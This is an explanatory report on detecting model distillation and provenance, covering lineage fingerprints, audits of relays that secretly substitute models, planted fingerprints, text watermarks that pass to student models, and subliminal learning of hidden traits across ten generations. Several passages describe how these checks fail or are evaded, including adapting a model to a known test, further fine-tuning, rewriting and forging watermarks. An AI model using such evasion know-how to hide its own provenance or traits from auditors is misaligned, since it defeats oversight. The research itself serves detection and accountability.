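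The main obstacle is that the test requires the original training data in order, which in practice only the developer has. An outsider would have to trust the developer's result unless the developer disclosed part of the order, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of the Wikipedia articles. The test requires less access to the suspect model, because a tester can roughly estimate its probabilities even from a service that returns only text. Kuditipudi and colleagues put the cost of a test at about $180 at the prices OpenAI charged for a small model in May 2025.

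Two other methods try to identify a model from text alone, without querying the model that produced it. The first looks for phrases in the text that match the training data and checks whether the matches come mostly from late in the training order. It needed more than a million tokens of text before the typical p-value fell below 0.05. The second retrains copies of the model on the last part of the training data in a new order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the copies do. With an OLMo model of 7 billion parameters, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, though results varied widely between trials.

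These text tests could supply some of the evidence missing from the invented chain. If T's provider obtained dataset D, it might be able to show that T wrote the answers even if it had kept no customer logs. But repeating even 1 percent of a frontier model's training would be expensive, and showing that T wrote D would not show that S1 learned from D. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models that had inherited weights, so it is still unclear whether any trace of the training order reaches a student through answers alone.

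### Shared mistakes

A teacher who suspects one pupil of copying from another learns little from the questions both got right and more from the wrong answers they share. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies a similar idea to models.

The investigator starts by giving the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The investigator keeps the questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly, choosing the same answer even when the options are reordered, and drops those where an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The best 40 questions become the source's fingerprint. The investigator then gives the suspect model each of these questions with the options in four different orders, for a total of 160 queries, and counts how often it chooses the source's answer.

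In one example, a fine-tuned version of the source model, a Qwen2.5 model, gave the same answer as the source on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained model from the newer Qwen3 family matched the source on only 10, the number expected from random guessing with four options.

The investigator needs the source model's numerical scores for each option to choose the questions, but needs only text from the suspect model. The method therefore suits a developer checking whether someone else's online service runs a copy of its model.

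Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. With a false positive rate of up to 1 percent allowed, Stemma found 87.8 percent of the related pairs, which would mean about 86 correct accusations and up to 7 false ones. At the same false positive rate, the test by Nikolić and colleagues found only 19.4 percent.

Much of that difference came from formatting. Chatbots normally receive a question inside a template that marks who is speaking, while a model with only basic training receives plain text. The older tests performed badly when comparing a plain-text source with a chatbot. When every model received plain text, the test by Nikolić and colleagues was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, although Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1 percent false positive rate. An investigator usually can't control how a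 service formats its prompts, so Stemma's advantage matters in practice.

All these results assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to defeat the test. Zhang, Safronov and Martin acknowledge that a developer who knew which public question set the test used could change the model's behaviour on it, and they suggest using private questions instead. They also warn against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone.

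### What relays actually serve

The same techniques can check whether a relay supplies the model it advertises. Qian reported that some relays secretly substitute cheaper models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They identified 17 relays, which they call "shadow APIs", whose addresses appeared in the code or documentation of 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited three of the relays, checking eight GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models at each.

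The main test used LLMmap, a program that sends a service a set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 combinations of relay and model, 11 (45.83 percent) failed because the answers most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually different from those of its official version. At two relays, the model sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model from Zhipu. Two relays appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

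Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured LLMmap's error rates on six services they set up, three that ran the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine services in 3 percent of trials and missed the substitutions in 5 percent. If all 24 of the relays' offerings had been genuine, a 3 percent error rate would have produced about one false alarm, not 11. Substitution therefore seems common at these relays. The evidence about any one relay is weaker, and the closest match in a database may not be the model that is running.

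A relay can also pass the identity test and still supply a worse service than the customer paid for. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three relays, but it scored about 37 percent there on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent through Google's official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the relays had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money, but could not confirm this.

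The audit covered only three popular relays and did not include Claude, so the failure rate may differ in the trade that Qian describes. The finding still matters for tracing datasets. If the relay in the invented chain had substituted another model, S1's developer might believe it had distilled T, and T's provider might accuse it of doing so, even though S1 had learned nothing from T.

### Naming the teacher from the student's text

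When a student model has learned only from a teacher's answers, an investigator has to look for the teacher's habits in the student's writing. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt. It traces individual sentences to a teacher, although its purpose was to explain why distillation improves reasoning, not to detect laundering.

They gave a distilled model new mathematics and science problems and split its answers into sentences. They then calculated how probable three models found each sentence in its context: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student afterwards. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its k tokens:

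p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)^(1/k)

Taking the mean keeps long sentences from looking improbable merely because they contain more tokens.

Suppose the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.70, the original student gives it 0.20, and the distilled student gives it 0.75. Liu and colleagues would attribute the sentence to the teacher, because the student was unlikely to write it before distillation. If the teacher and the original student both gave the sentence 0.30 and the distilled student gave it 0.75, they would call it "boosted", meaning that distillation strengthened a tendency the student already had. The remaining sentences either fit the original student better or are about equally probable under all three models.

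One analysis covered three publicly available students, two of which DeepSeek had distilled from its own reasoning models. Across most of the answers' length, more than 70 percent of sentences were teacher sentences or boosted ones. Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the models analyse the problem and plan. The teacher's habits had therefore carried over to problems that were not in the training data, as an investigator would need them to.

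But the method starts with a known teacher and can't search for an unknown one. A high share of "teacher" sentences would not prove that the investigator had picked the right candidate, because the label means only that the candidate assigns a sentence a much higher probability than the original student did. Another strong reasoning model might assign it a similar probability. An investigator would need to show that the suspected teacher stands out by running the same comparison with several models that could not have been the teacher, as Nikolić and colleagues do with their controls.

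The investigator would also need the student as it was before distillation. If S1's weights are public and its developer started from an open model, comparing weights could identify that model. T's provider could then supply T's probabilities. If S1 is available only as a service, or its developer built it from scratch, nobody outside the company has the original student to compare with S1.

### Other reasons for a resemblance

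Two models can share habits for innocent reasons. They may have learned from the same public datasets, as the two Pythia models did. A model may also have picked up another's habits from chatbot text in such datasets and on the web, even if its developer didn't intend to distil anything. Using older models as controls makes this problem worse because they learned from a web with less chatbot text, so any recent model would look unusually close to Claude by comparison.

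Two models can also resemble each other because they share an ancestor. If two companies fine-tune Qwen separately, their models will resemble each other more than either resembles Llama, though neither company took anything from the other. The investigator should also compare the suspect model with Qwen, to see whether the suspect is any closer to the other company's model than to their shared ancestor. A model with several ancestors may need several such comparisons.

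When one company's model introduces itself as another company's model, that is weak evidence of distillation, although people often cite it. A language model cannot inspect its own origins, so when asked its name, it produces a likely answer based on its training and instructions. The web is full of conversations in which a chatbot says it is ChatGPT, and a model trained on enough of them may give the same answer. Suppose 30 percent of models distilled from Claude sometimes called themselves Claude, and so did 10 percent of other models. A model calling itself Claude would then only triple the odds that it was distilled from Claude.

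The name is also easy to change. A developer can remove it from the training data, or instruct the finished model to use a different one. A service that gives another company's name may be forwarding requests to that company's model, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, rather than running a student. A model's claim about its name may justify further tests, but it shouldn't count for much in an accusation.

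### Planted fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before release instead of relying on accidental resemblance. Earlier methods usually taught the model to give a secret response to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same response to that question, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But a student model won't learn the response unless its developer happens to ask the original model the secret question, so these fingerprints rarely pass through distillation.

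*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called PROSE, which instead trains a writing habit into the model being protected. The developer chooses a subject, such as mathematics, and a private set of sentence structures for stating conclusions. Each structure specifies how the ideas in a sentence relate but not the wording. For example, one might specify how a conclusion connects a calculation to its numerical result. The developer has another model write answers that end with these structures, checks that they do, and fine-tunes the protected model on an equal mix of these and ordinary answers. The protected model then uses the structures when it answers mathematical questions but not when it discusses other subjects.

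To test a suspect, the developer asks it 100 ordinary mathematics questions and counts the answers whose conclusions have one of the private structures. Some will match by accident, so Sun and colleagues set the threshold with the formula

threshold = n p₀ + √((n / 2) ln(1 / α))

where n is the number of questions, p₀ is the highest plausible rate of accidental matches, and α is the false positive rate they are willing to accept. They estimated from unmarked models that p₀ was at most 0.0295 and set α at 0.001. This gives 2.95 + 18.58, which they rounded up to 22. A suspect with more than 22 matches counts as carrying the fingerprint.

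PROSE identified its fingerprint in all 57 tests on three marked models, including after compression and after another program reworded the answers. It didn't flag any of the three unmarked models. Three models are far too few to confirm a false positive rate of one in a thousand, so that figure depends on the assumptions in the formula. One assumption is that unfamiliar models match by accident no more often than the models used to estimate p₀. This could be false for a model that naturally phrased its conclusions similarly.

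Sun and colleagues also tested whether the fingerprint passes to a student. They trained students on 1,000 answers from a marked model with 3 billion parameters, varying how many of the questions were school mathematics problems. With no mathematics problems, the student did not acquire the fingerprint. With just 50, it used the private structures in 57 of 100 test answers, well above the threshold. With more mathematics problems, the number rose to about 90. The five older methods tested in the same way failed every time.

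This is the most promising result here for detecting distillation, because the student was trained only on the teacher's answers and the developer could find the fingerprint from the student's text alone. But the test covered only one small teacher and one distillation step. A distiller who collected only programming answers would not pick up a fingerprint planted in mathematics, so a provider would have to mark every subject it wanted to protect, probably starting with the most valuable or dangerous.

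A planted fingerprint also removes some innocent explanations, because two models that learned independently from the same public data wouldn't be expected to share a private sentence structure. But marked answers could still have reached the student through the web or a public dataset, which is a real concern because the experiment needed so few of them. If T's customers posted enough of its answers online, a developer who had never dealt with T or a relay might end up with a student that carries T's fingerprint. The fingerprint would then be good evidence that T's answers reached the student, but not of how they got there.

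PROSE changes the model itself, so the habit stays even if somebody steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere. A provider whose model stays on its own servers can instead add a secret pattern to each answer as the model writes it. Antidistillation fingerprinting does this with a pattern designed specifically for student models to inherit.

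## Watermarks that pass from a teacher's text to a student

An output watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's text using a secret key. Engineers developed watermarks to help people recognise AI-written text, such as school essays or fake news articles. Watermarks matter for distillation because a student model trained on watermarked text can learn the pattern and faintly reproduce it in its own output.

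### Favouring "green" tokens

A language model writes each token by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Often several tokens would do. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "overcast" and "grey" might be about equally likely, and readers won't care which one appears. A watermark is a pattern hidden in choices like this.

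In a widely used scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the provider's software makes a new "green list" of tokens for each position in the text. It runs the last few tokens and the secret key through a hash function to get a number that looks random, then uses that number to choose which tokens are green, say a quarter of the vocabulary. The other tokens are red. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token, converts the scores to probabilities, and draws a token.

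With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and each started at 50 percent, "overcast" rises to 88 percent. If a red token started at 99 percent and the only alternative is green, the red token still has a 93 percent chance, so predictable text carries little of the mark. But the chance of the wrong token has risen from 1 percent to about 7 percent, which is why this kind of watermark can make answers worse.

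Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists for a piece of text and count the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 25 percent green tokens, or 100 in a 400-token text. A count of 140 is unlikely to be chance, because that many would occur by chance in fewer than one text in 100,000.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Another family of watermarks, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, uses the key to replace the random draw. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe the basic version. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

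R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and gets R = 0.5, while "grey" has 0.4 and gets R = 0.8. The results are 0.31 and 0.57, so the software writes "grey". Averaged over all possible keys, each token still comes up exactly as often as the model intended. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, and someone with the key can check for that. The drawback is that the same prompt and key always produce the same answer.

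SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this with a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's usual probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, a keyed function assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value in each pair advances, and the software breaks ties at random.

Suppose a tournament has one round, "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. Half the time, the two candidates are the same word. The other half, "overcast" wins, which raises its overall chance to 75 percent. After other preceding words, the key gives "grey" the higher score just as often, so neither word has a lasting advantage. Real systems use more rounds and calculate the result without drawing all the candidates. The detector checks the tokens in a text for an excess of 1s.

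### How a student inherits the mark

The idea of tracing training data through a model came from image recognition. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues write in *Watermark Basins* (2026) that in 2020 researchers found traces of subtly altered images in models trained on them, even when only 1 percent of the images were marked. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues extended this to text in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). Their term, radioactivity, now refers to a student model inheriting its teacher's watermark.

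The student learns the watermark from the teacher's answers. If the teacher chose green tokens unusually often after the word "therefore", the student learns a slight preference for the same tokens after that word. The student never receives the key, and the distiller can't see the pattern without the key.

A student inherits the watermark more easily when the green list depends on only the last token, because the training data then contains thousands of examples of each list. When the list depends on the last three tokens, most combinations appear only a few times.

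To test a suspect model, someone with the key gives it n passages that end in different tokens, reads the next token it writes after each, and calculates g, the share of those tokens that are green. An innocent model should score close to γ, the share of the vocabulary on each list. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, calculate the p-value as

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

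Suppose γ is 0.25 and the suspect writes 28 percent green tokens over 5,000 passages. Then

p = exp(−2 × 5,000 × 0.03²) = exp(−9) ≈ 0.00012

With only 500 passages, the same 28 percent would give p ≈ 0.41, which is no evidence. The passages need different endings because a repeated ending would reuse the same green list, and a single chance match would be counted many times. The formula is designed to overestimate the p-value, and a more exact calculation for 5,000 passages gives a value below one in a million.

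Because the provider chose the key at random, a preference for that key's green lists has to come from text written under it. So the provider doesn't need to find the right control models, which it would need for a natural fingerprint. As with PROSE, though, the text may have reached the developer innocently.

### Choosing tokens the student will absorb

An ordinary green list promotes every green token equally, including those that barely fit the sentence. Promoting these poorly fitting tokens makes the answer worse and teaches the student little. Xu and colleagues instead use a proxy model to stand in for the student, whose design the provider doesn't know. They adapted the idea from a method meant to make a teacher's answers less useful to distillers.

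Before each token, the proxy calculates its own probability, q, for every candidate. The software adds up the probabilities of the green ones to get L. It then adjusts the teacher's score for each token in proportion to

q × (1 − L) for a green token, and −q × L for a red one.

Suppose the proxy gives 0.5 to a green token A, 0.4 to a red token B, and 0.1 to a green token C. L is 0.6, so the adjustments are +0.20 for A, −0.24 for B and +0.04 for C. The usual scheme would have raised A and C by the same amount. The adjustment estimates how much training on a token would increase the proxy's own probability of choosing green tokens. Calculating this exactly would be too slow because it would need a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, so Xu and colleagues use an approximation. They prove it exact only when training changes just the model's last layer.

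On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary green list gave a p-value of 0.09 for the student and the new method gave 0.01, at settings where the teacher answered equally well under both schemes. The new method also did better on conversation and programming, and when the student's design differed from the proxy's.

A p-value of 0.01 is still too weak for an accusation, though more test passages would lower it if the student's preference is real. The method still alters the teacher's answers, and the provider has to run a second model alongside the teacher for every token it sells.

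### Testing with the student's training text

TextSeal, which researchers at Meta published in May 2026, builds on the rule of picking the token v with the largest R_v^(1/p_v). It uses two keys, one for about 90 percent of tokens and the other for the rest, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Human judges compared 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers without knowing which was which. They preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and the rest were ties.

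Sander, Chang and colleagues also used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model to teach mathematics to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. They trained the student separately on text marked with TextSeal, SynthID or the single-key version, and on text with no watermark. All three watermarks passed to the student. For TextSeal, the p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, which effectively rules out chance.

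The watermarked answers were at least as useful to the distiller as unmarked ones. The student's GSM8K score rose from 64.5 percent to 79.9 percent after training on answers watermarked with TextSeal, and to 75.5 percent after training on unmarked answers. A watermark like this deters distillation only if distillers expect someone to detect it and act on it.

The researchers got such a tiny p-value because they had unusually good access. They fed the student the same text it had trained on and recorded its most likely next token at each position, which requires both the student's weights and its training text. A provider that has linked a pool of accounts to a laboratory may have that text in its own logs, and several of the accused Chinese companies publish their models' weights. The provider could then test whether a published model had trained on the logged answers. The test would be much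 harder if the answers had reached the developer through a data seller, unless the provider got hold of the dataset.

### A mark inside the weights

*WoE Wrote It* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) protects a model whose weights might be stolen by putting the mark into the weights, as PROSE did with sentence structures. The method applies to "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token.

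The owner secretly picks three experts and trains them to favour a fixed green list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to find the positions where those experts would have been active. The owner then compares the number of green tokens at those positions with the number expected from an unmarked copy of the model.

Across eight models, the method recognised an average of 92.5 percent of marked texts from 300 tokens each, at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. The researchers also distilled two of the models into a Llama model that has no experts, using 40,000 passages from each teacher. The method still flagged 79 percent of one student's texts and 81 percent of the other's. It flagged 1.4 and 1.3 percent of texts from students whose teachers had no watermark.

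These rates are for single texts. Twenty texts from the same service could be much stronger evidence, but if a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's text happens to use some of the green tokens unusually often, many of its texts may trigger false alarms together.

The false positive rate also depends on which innocent texts the owner uses to set the threshold. When te Lintelo and colleagues used only text from the unmarked version of one model, the test wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of human writing. Using four kinds of innocent text brought the average rate for each kind close to 1 percent. Even then, the test flagged up to 5.5 percent of innocent text from models set to always pick the most likely token. An investigator who finds a text online usually doesn't know what settings produced it.

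Marking the experts lowered the models' benchmark scores by 0.4 percentage points on average, but by 1.8 points on a programming test. A company that sells a coding assistant might find that drop too large.

### Finding the watermark without the weights

If a suspect model is available only as an online service, the teacher's provider can test only its answers. The 2024 study by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues included a test for this case, which counts favoured tokens in the suspect's answers only where they follow token sequences that also appear in a collection of the teacher's marked text. Longer sequences recur less often, and the test also loses most of its power when the teacher's answers were less varied.

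Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, also at Meta, published an alternative in October 2026. They first trained the same base model twice on one teacher's solutions to the same problems, once with a watermark and once without. Comparing the two students' weights showed which changes came from the watermark and which came from learning mathematics. Moving the weights slightly further in the watermark's direction destroyed the signal, but it remained detectable after much larger moves in the mathematical direction. They call the region where the signal persists a "watermark basin".

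Their test, WM-Basin, looks for the same changes using only the suspect's text:

1. The tester asks the suspect about 1,900 mathematics problems and runs its answers through a small, unmarked "probe" model. For each answer, the tester calculates a gradient, which is the list of changes to the probe's weights that would make it more likely to write that answer. The average of these lists describes the suspect.
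2. The tester does the same with the teacher's answers to other problems, written under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that the provider has never used to serve customers.
3. All these lists look alike because every answer is a mathematical solution. The tester uses 43 unrelated models to find the 100 main patterns they share, and removes those patterns. Sionic AI had to do something similar when it subtracted the averages from Solar's and GLM's weights.
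4. The tester calculates the cosine similarity between what remains of the suspect's list and what remains of each key's list, then ranks the real key against the decoys.

The p-value is

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / 1,000

The p-value is 0.001 if the real key ranks first and 0.01 if nine decoys match or beat it. For a model that was not trained on the teacher's watermarked text, the real key is another random key and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking.

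Preparing the thousand keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics chip, but the tester can reuse them. Testing each new suspect model took about 1.6 hours, which is feasible for any large AI company.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues distilled one teacher into 24 student designs, 50 times each, producing 1,200 students per watermark setting. The table gives the share of students that each test detected at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

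| Preceding tokens that determine the mark | WM-Basin | 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

WM-Basin mostly missed students that had failed to learn mathematics. At the three-token setting, it caught 88 percent of the students built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved about nine in ten GSM8K problems, but only 4 percent of those built on the smallest base model, which solved almost none. However, it also caught only 24 percent of the students built on Qwen3-8B-Base, which solved 87 percent of the problems. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues' conclusion that a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the ability it wanted is therefore too strong.

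The comparison also somewhat overstates the new test's advantage, because it uses the plain form of the old test. A refined form gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible tokens. In a smaller comparison of 50 students, the refined form raised the old test's detection rate from 28 to 60 percent at the one-token setting. It made no difference at the three-token setting, where the old test stayed at 2 percent and WM-Basin reached 84 percent.

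### Where WM-Basin fails

In the main experiments, every answer in the student's training set carried the watermark. When Chang, Elsahar and colleagues replaced 90 percent or more of them with unmarked answers, WM-Basin did no better than chance. Even at a looser false positive rate of 1 percent, it caught over 90 percent of the students only when at least about three-quarters of the answers were marked. These figures are for the three-token setting. They are discouraging for a provider whose outputs are mixed with those of many others. The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI accuses DeepSeek of distilling twelve American models, so any one of them might account for only a small part of its training data.

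This insensitivity protects some innocent developers, because a company whose training data includes a few percent of Claude-written text from the web would probably not trigger the test. But the training sets in the experiment had only 1,900 answers, and 10 percent of a million answers might leave a clearer trace. A developer who unknowingly downloaded a dataset made up entirely of Claude's answers could still trigger it.

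The tester also has to ask about the right subject. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues gave 100 students new problems from the collection that had supplied their training questions, and WM-Basin detected 96 of them at the one-token setting. It detected 56 with another set of mathematics problems called MATH, 3 with GSM8K, and none with programming or general conversation. A provider that suspects a rival of copying its programming skills would therefore need to test with similar programming tasks, and a negative result would be little evidence about other subjects.

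Further fine-tuning also hides the signal. At the one-token setting, WM-Basin detected the signal in every student before further training, in none after fine-tuning on clean science and programming examples, and in 3 percent after fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics examples. Reinforcement learning left the signal intact. Developers often fine-tune a model in several rounds for ordinary commercial reasons, so the signal could become undetectable without anyone trying to remove it. Each additional model in a distillation chain adds more training.

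But the watermark was still in the weights. A test that used the weights and the original training text detected it in 52 percent of the students fine-tuned on science and programming and 89 percent of the multilingual group, at the same false positive rate.

A watermark test can also flag innocent models more often than its stated false positive rate, because that rate is an average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, and the provider uses one particular key. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues checked 1,000 keys against 43 innocent models, each at three settings, with the threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate. The typical key wrongly flagged 4.3 percent, but the worst flagged between 23 and 26 percent, depending on the watermark setting. Testing so many keys on so few models will produce some high rates by chance, but with a perfectly calibrated test, the worst key would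 rarely have exceeded 13.5 percent. A provider should therefore check its own key on models that can't have learned from its text before it accuses anyone.

### Claude's watermark and the EU's rules

Providers have begun to mark text mainly because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires them to make certain AI-generated content detectable by machine. The article's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the marks must be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

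In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for complying (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), one section covers companies that provide AI systems, and the other covers those that use them, who must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking because text that short contains too little evidence.

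Anthropic signed the code in July and counts about 190 other signatories. Its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. Models launched since 2 August have carried the mark from the start, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, also from Anthropic, now lists 19 marked models, although six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. The mark applies worldwide, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that users can't turn it off.

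Google already uses SynthID in Gemini. Anthropic says other major developers, which it does not name, have signed the code and will add their own watermarks. According to AI World's *Anthropic starts watermarking Claude's output* (2026), systems already on the market have until the end of the year to comply.

Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini. For now, Anthropic offers detection only to approved organisations, including regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers, and to some businesses that have to check their own Claude outputs. Both groups use Anthropic's detection service, so they don't need the key.

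### From a mark on text to evidence about a model

The EU's rules are meant to help people tell whether a text came from an AI system. A provider investigating distillation wants to know whether another model was trained on its text, which is much harder to establish.

Claude's mark could help most when a data seller has a dataset that nobody has trained on yet. If T in the invented chain were Claude, its answers would still carry the mark after the relay forwarded them and the data seller put them into dataset D. Anthropic could run D through its detector without having to find a student model. The result would also help show whether the relay had used Claude or secretly substituted a cheaper model.

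Finding Claude's mark in a dataset wouldn't identify the account that requested the answers, because Anthropic says the mark contains no information about users. It also wouldn't prove that Claude wrote the dataset from scratch, because the mark also appears when Claude translates or heavily edits somebody else's text.

The mark could show that S1 learned from D only if it survived training. Anthropic presents its watermark as a way to comply with EU law, and its announcement doesn't mention distillation. The closest published evidence is encouraging. With a SynthID watermark that depended on three preceding tokens, WM-Basin caught 78 percent of 50 students at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. Claude's mark depends on "a few words that come before", so these results are probably a better guide than the stronger ones for one-token watermarks. But every training answer in that experiment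 was marked, the tester chose the right subject, and nobody trained the students further.

Students trained on Claude's code may be especially difficult to catch. Chinese laboratories have sought Claude's coding ability in particular, and Anthropic says code generally contains less of the watermark because changing a token often breaks a program. Claude can word its comments and explanations more freely, so a student trained on those as well would be easier to catch than one trained on the code alone.

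The watermark also came too late for the campaigns that Anthropic has described, which ran until July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than two weeks before the first marked Claude model, so the watermark can't show whether K3 trained on Fable 5's answers. It could only provide evidence about models that later trained on Claude's text.

Outsiders can't easily check a provider's result, because WM-Basin requires the teacher's answers under the real key and hundreds of decoy keys, and only the provider or an auditor it authorises can produce them. A developer accused by a competitor would therefore have good reason to demand an independent test.

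Rewriting a teacher's text can weaken its watermark, so failing to detect the watermark in a student model doesn't prove that the developer didn't train on that text. Researchers have also forged watermarks on text that the watermarked model didn't write, so a positive result needs support from account logs, purchase records or the developer's own training files.

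## What remains detectable after several rounds of distillation

Almost every published test for distillation compares a teacher with its own student (T and S1 in the invented chain). The product on sale, P, is two hops past S1. Anyone checking whether P derives partly from T has much less evidence to work with.

### The evidence at each hop

When the relay queries T, T's provider records the account, the payment details, the prompts and the answers. Each answer carries T's watermark at full strength. The data seller then packages the answers as dataset D. If nobody rewrites the answers, they keep the watermark and T's style, but nothing in D shows which account requested them.

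After S1 trains on D, the only traces of T in it are a slight bias towards the tokens that T's watermark favoured and some of T's habits in planning and wording answers. S1's weights can be used to identify only its base model.

If S1 is a paid service, S2's developer creates new account records when it collects answers from S1. S1's developer holds those records and has little reason to share them with T's provider, since doing so would invite questions about D. If S1's developer has published the weights, S2's developer can run S1 privately, and no outsider will have any records.

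P runs S2, perhaps after some fine-tuning, so S2's weights pass from one holder to the next. Black-box lineage tests could link P to S2 even if P's owner never mentions it.

| Hop | Account records | Weights | T's style | T's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T to relay | With T's provider | None pass | Complete | Full strength |
| Relay to D | With the relay and data seller | None pass | Complete, unless rewritten | Full strength, unless rewritten |
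| D to S1 | Purchase records at most | Point to S1's base model | Partly inherited | Weak bias |
| S1 to S2 | With S1's developer, if S1 is a service | Point to S2's base model | Untested | Untested |
| S2 to P | A contract or a download | Match S2 closely | As in S2 | As in S2, or weaker after fine-tuning |

An investigator could try to prove each link separately instead of looking for T's traces in P, but would then be less sure of the whole chain than of any single link. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of three links (T to S1, S1 to S2, and S2 to P) should be only about 73 percent sure of the whole chain, if the doubts are independent. Even a proven chain wouldn't show that a particular ability passed from T to P. For example, S1 may have learned programming from T, but S2's developer may have asked S1 only for translations.

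### Students of students

There appears to be no published test of a watermark in a student's student. Methods that look for a teacher's style have the same limitation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) identifies a model's teacher by comparing the model with an earlier version from the same line. This method picked the right teacher for DeepSeek's distilled models, but it was tested only on students that had one teacher and were distilled in the last stage of training. The paper also leaves open what happens if a second model rewrites the teacher's answers before the student sees them, when the test might point to either model, a mixture of both, or neither.

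One experiment, by Mansurov and colleagues, followed leaked test answers through five rounds of distillation. The answers reached the first student through legitimate medical questions, and each student then taught a new one. When the students learned only from their teachers' numerical scores, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 74.75 percent in the first student to 72.22 percent in the fifth, a loss of five questions out of 198. When the medical dataset's own correct answers supplied 40 percent of the training signal, accuracy fell from 70.71 to 54.04 percent, still about twice what a student scored without a teacher.

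Each result comes from a single run with tiny models that had access to their teachers' scores, and the "ability" was a set of memorised answers. If real skills held up as well as those answers did, S2 could keep most of what T taught S1 while carrying much weaker evidence of it.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits can pass down a chain without appearing in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher with some trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, writes sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything else the teacher wrote. A student trains on the numbers and acquires the preference.

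The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights in some direction, and imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights in the same direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that a sufficiently small step of imitation, on any data, can't move such a student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a single step, so its guarantee doesn't extend to the many steps of ordinary training.

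Vo and colleagues extended the experiment to ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls, had each copy continue 30,000 number sequences, and kept only answers made of digits and punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on those answers and used the numbers it wrote to train the next copy. When asked to choose an animal, the three original teachers named an owl every time. Their students did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The unmodified Qwen never named an owl in 300 answers.

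Most of the loss came at the first step. The first student kept 55.6 percent of the teachers' rate of naming an owl, and each later generation kept about 90 percent of the previous one's rate on average. If every generation had kept only 55.6 percent, the tenth would have named an owl in about 0.3 percent of answers. The first step is not quite comparable with the rest, because the teachers had trained on text about owls and every later model trained on numbers.

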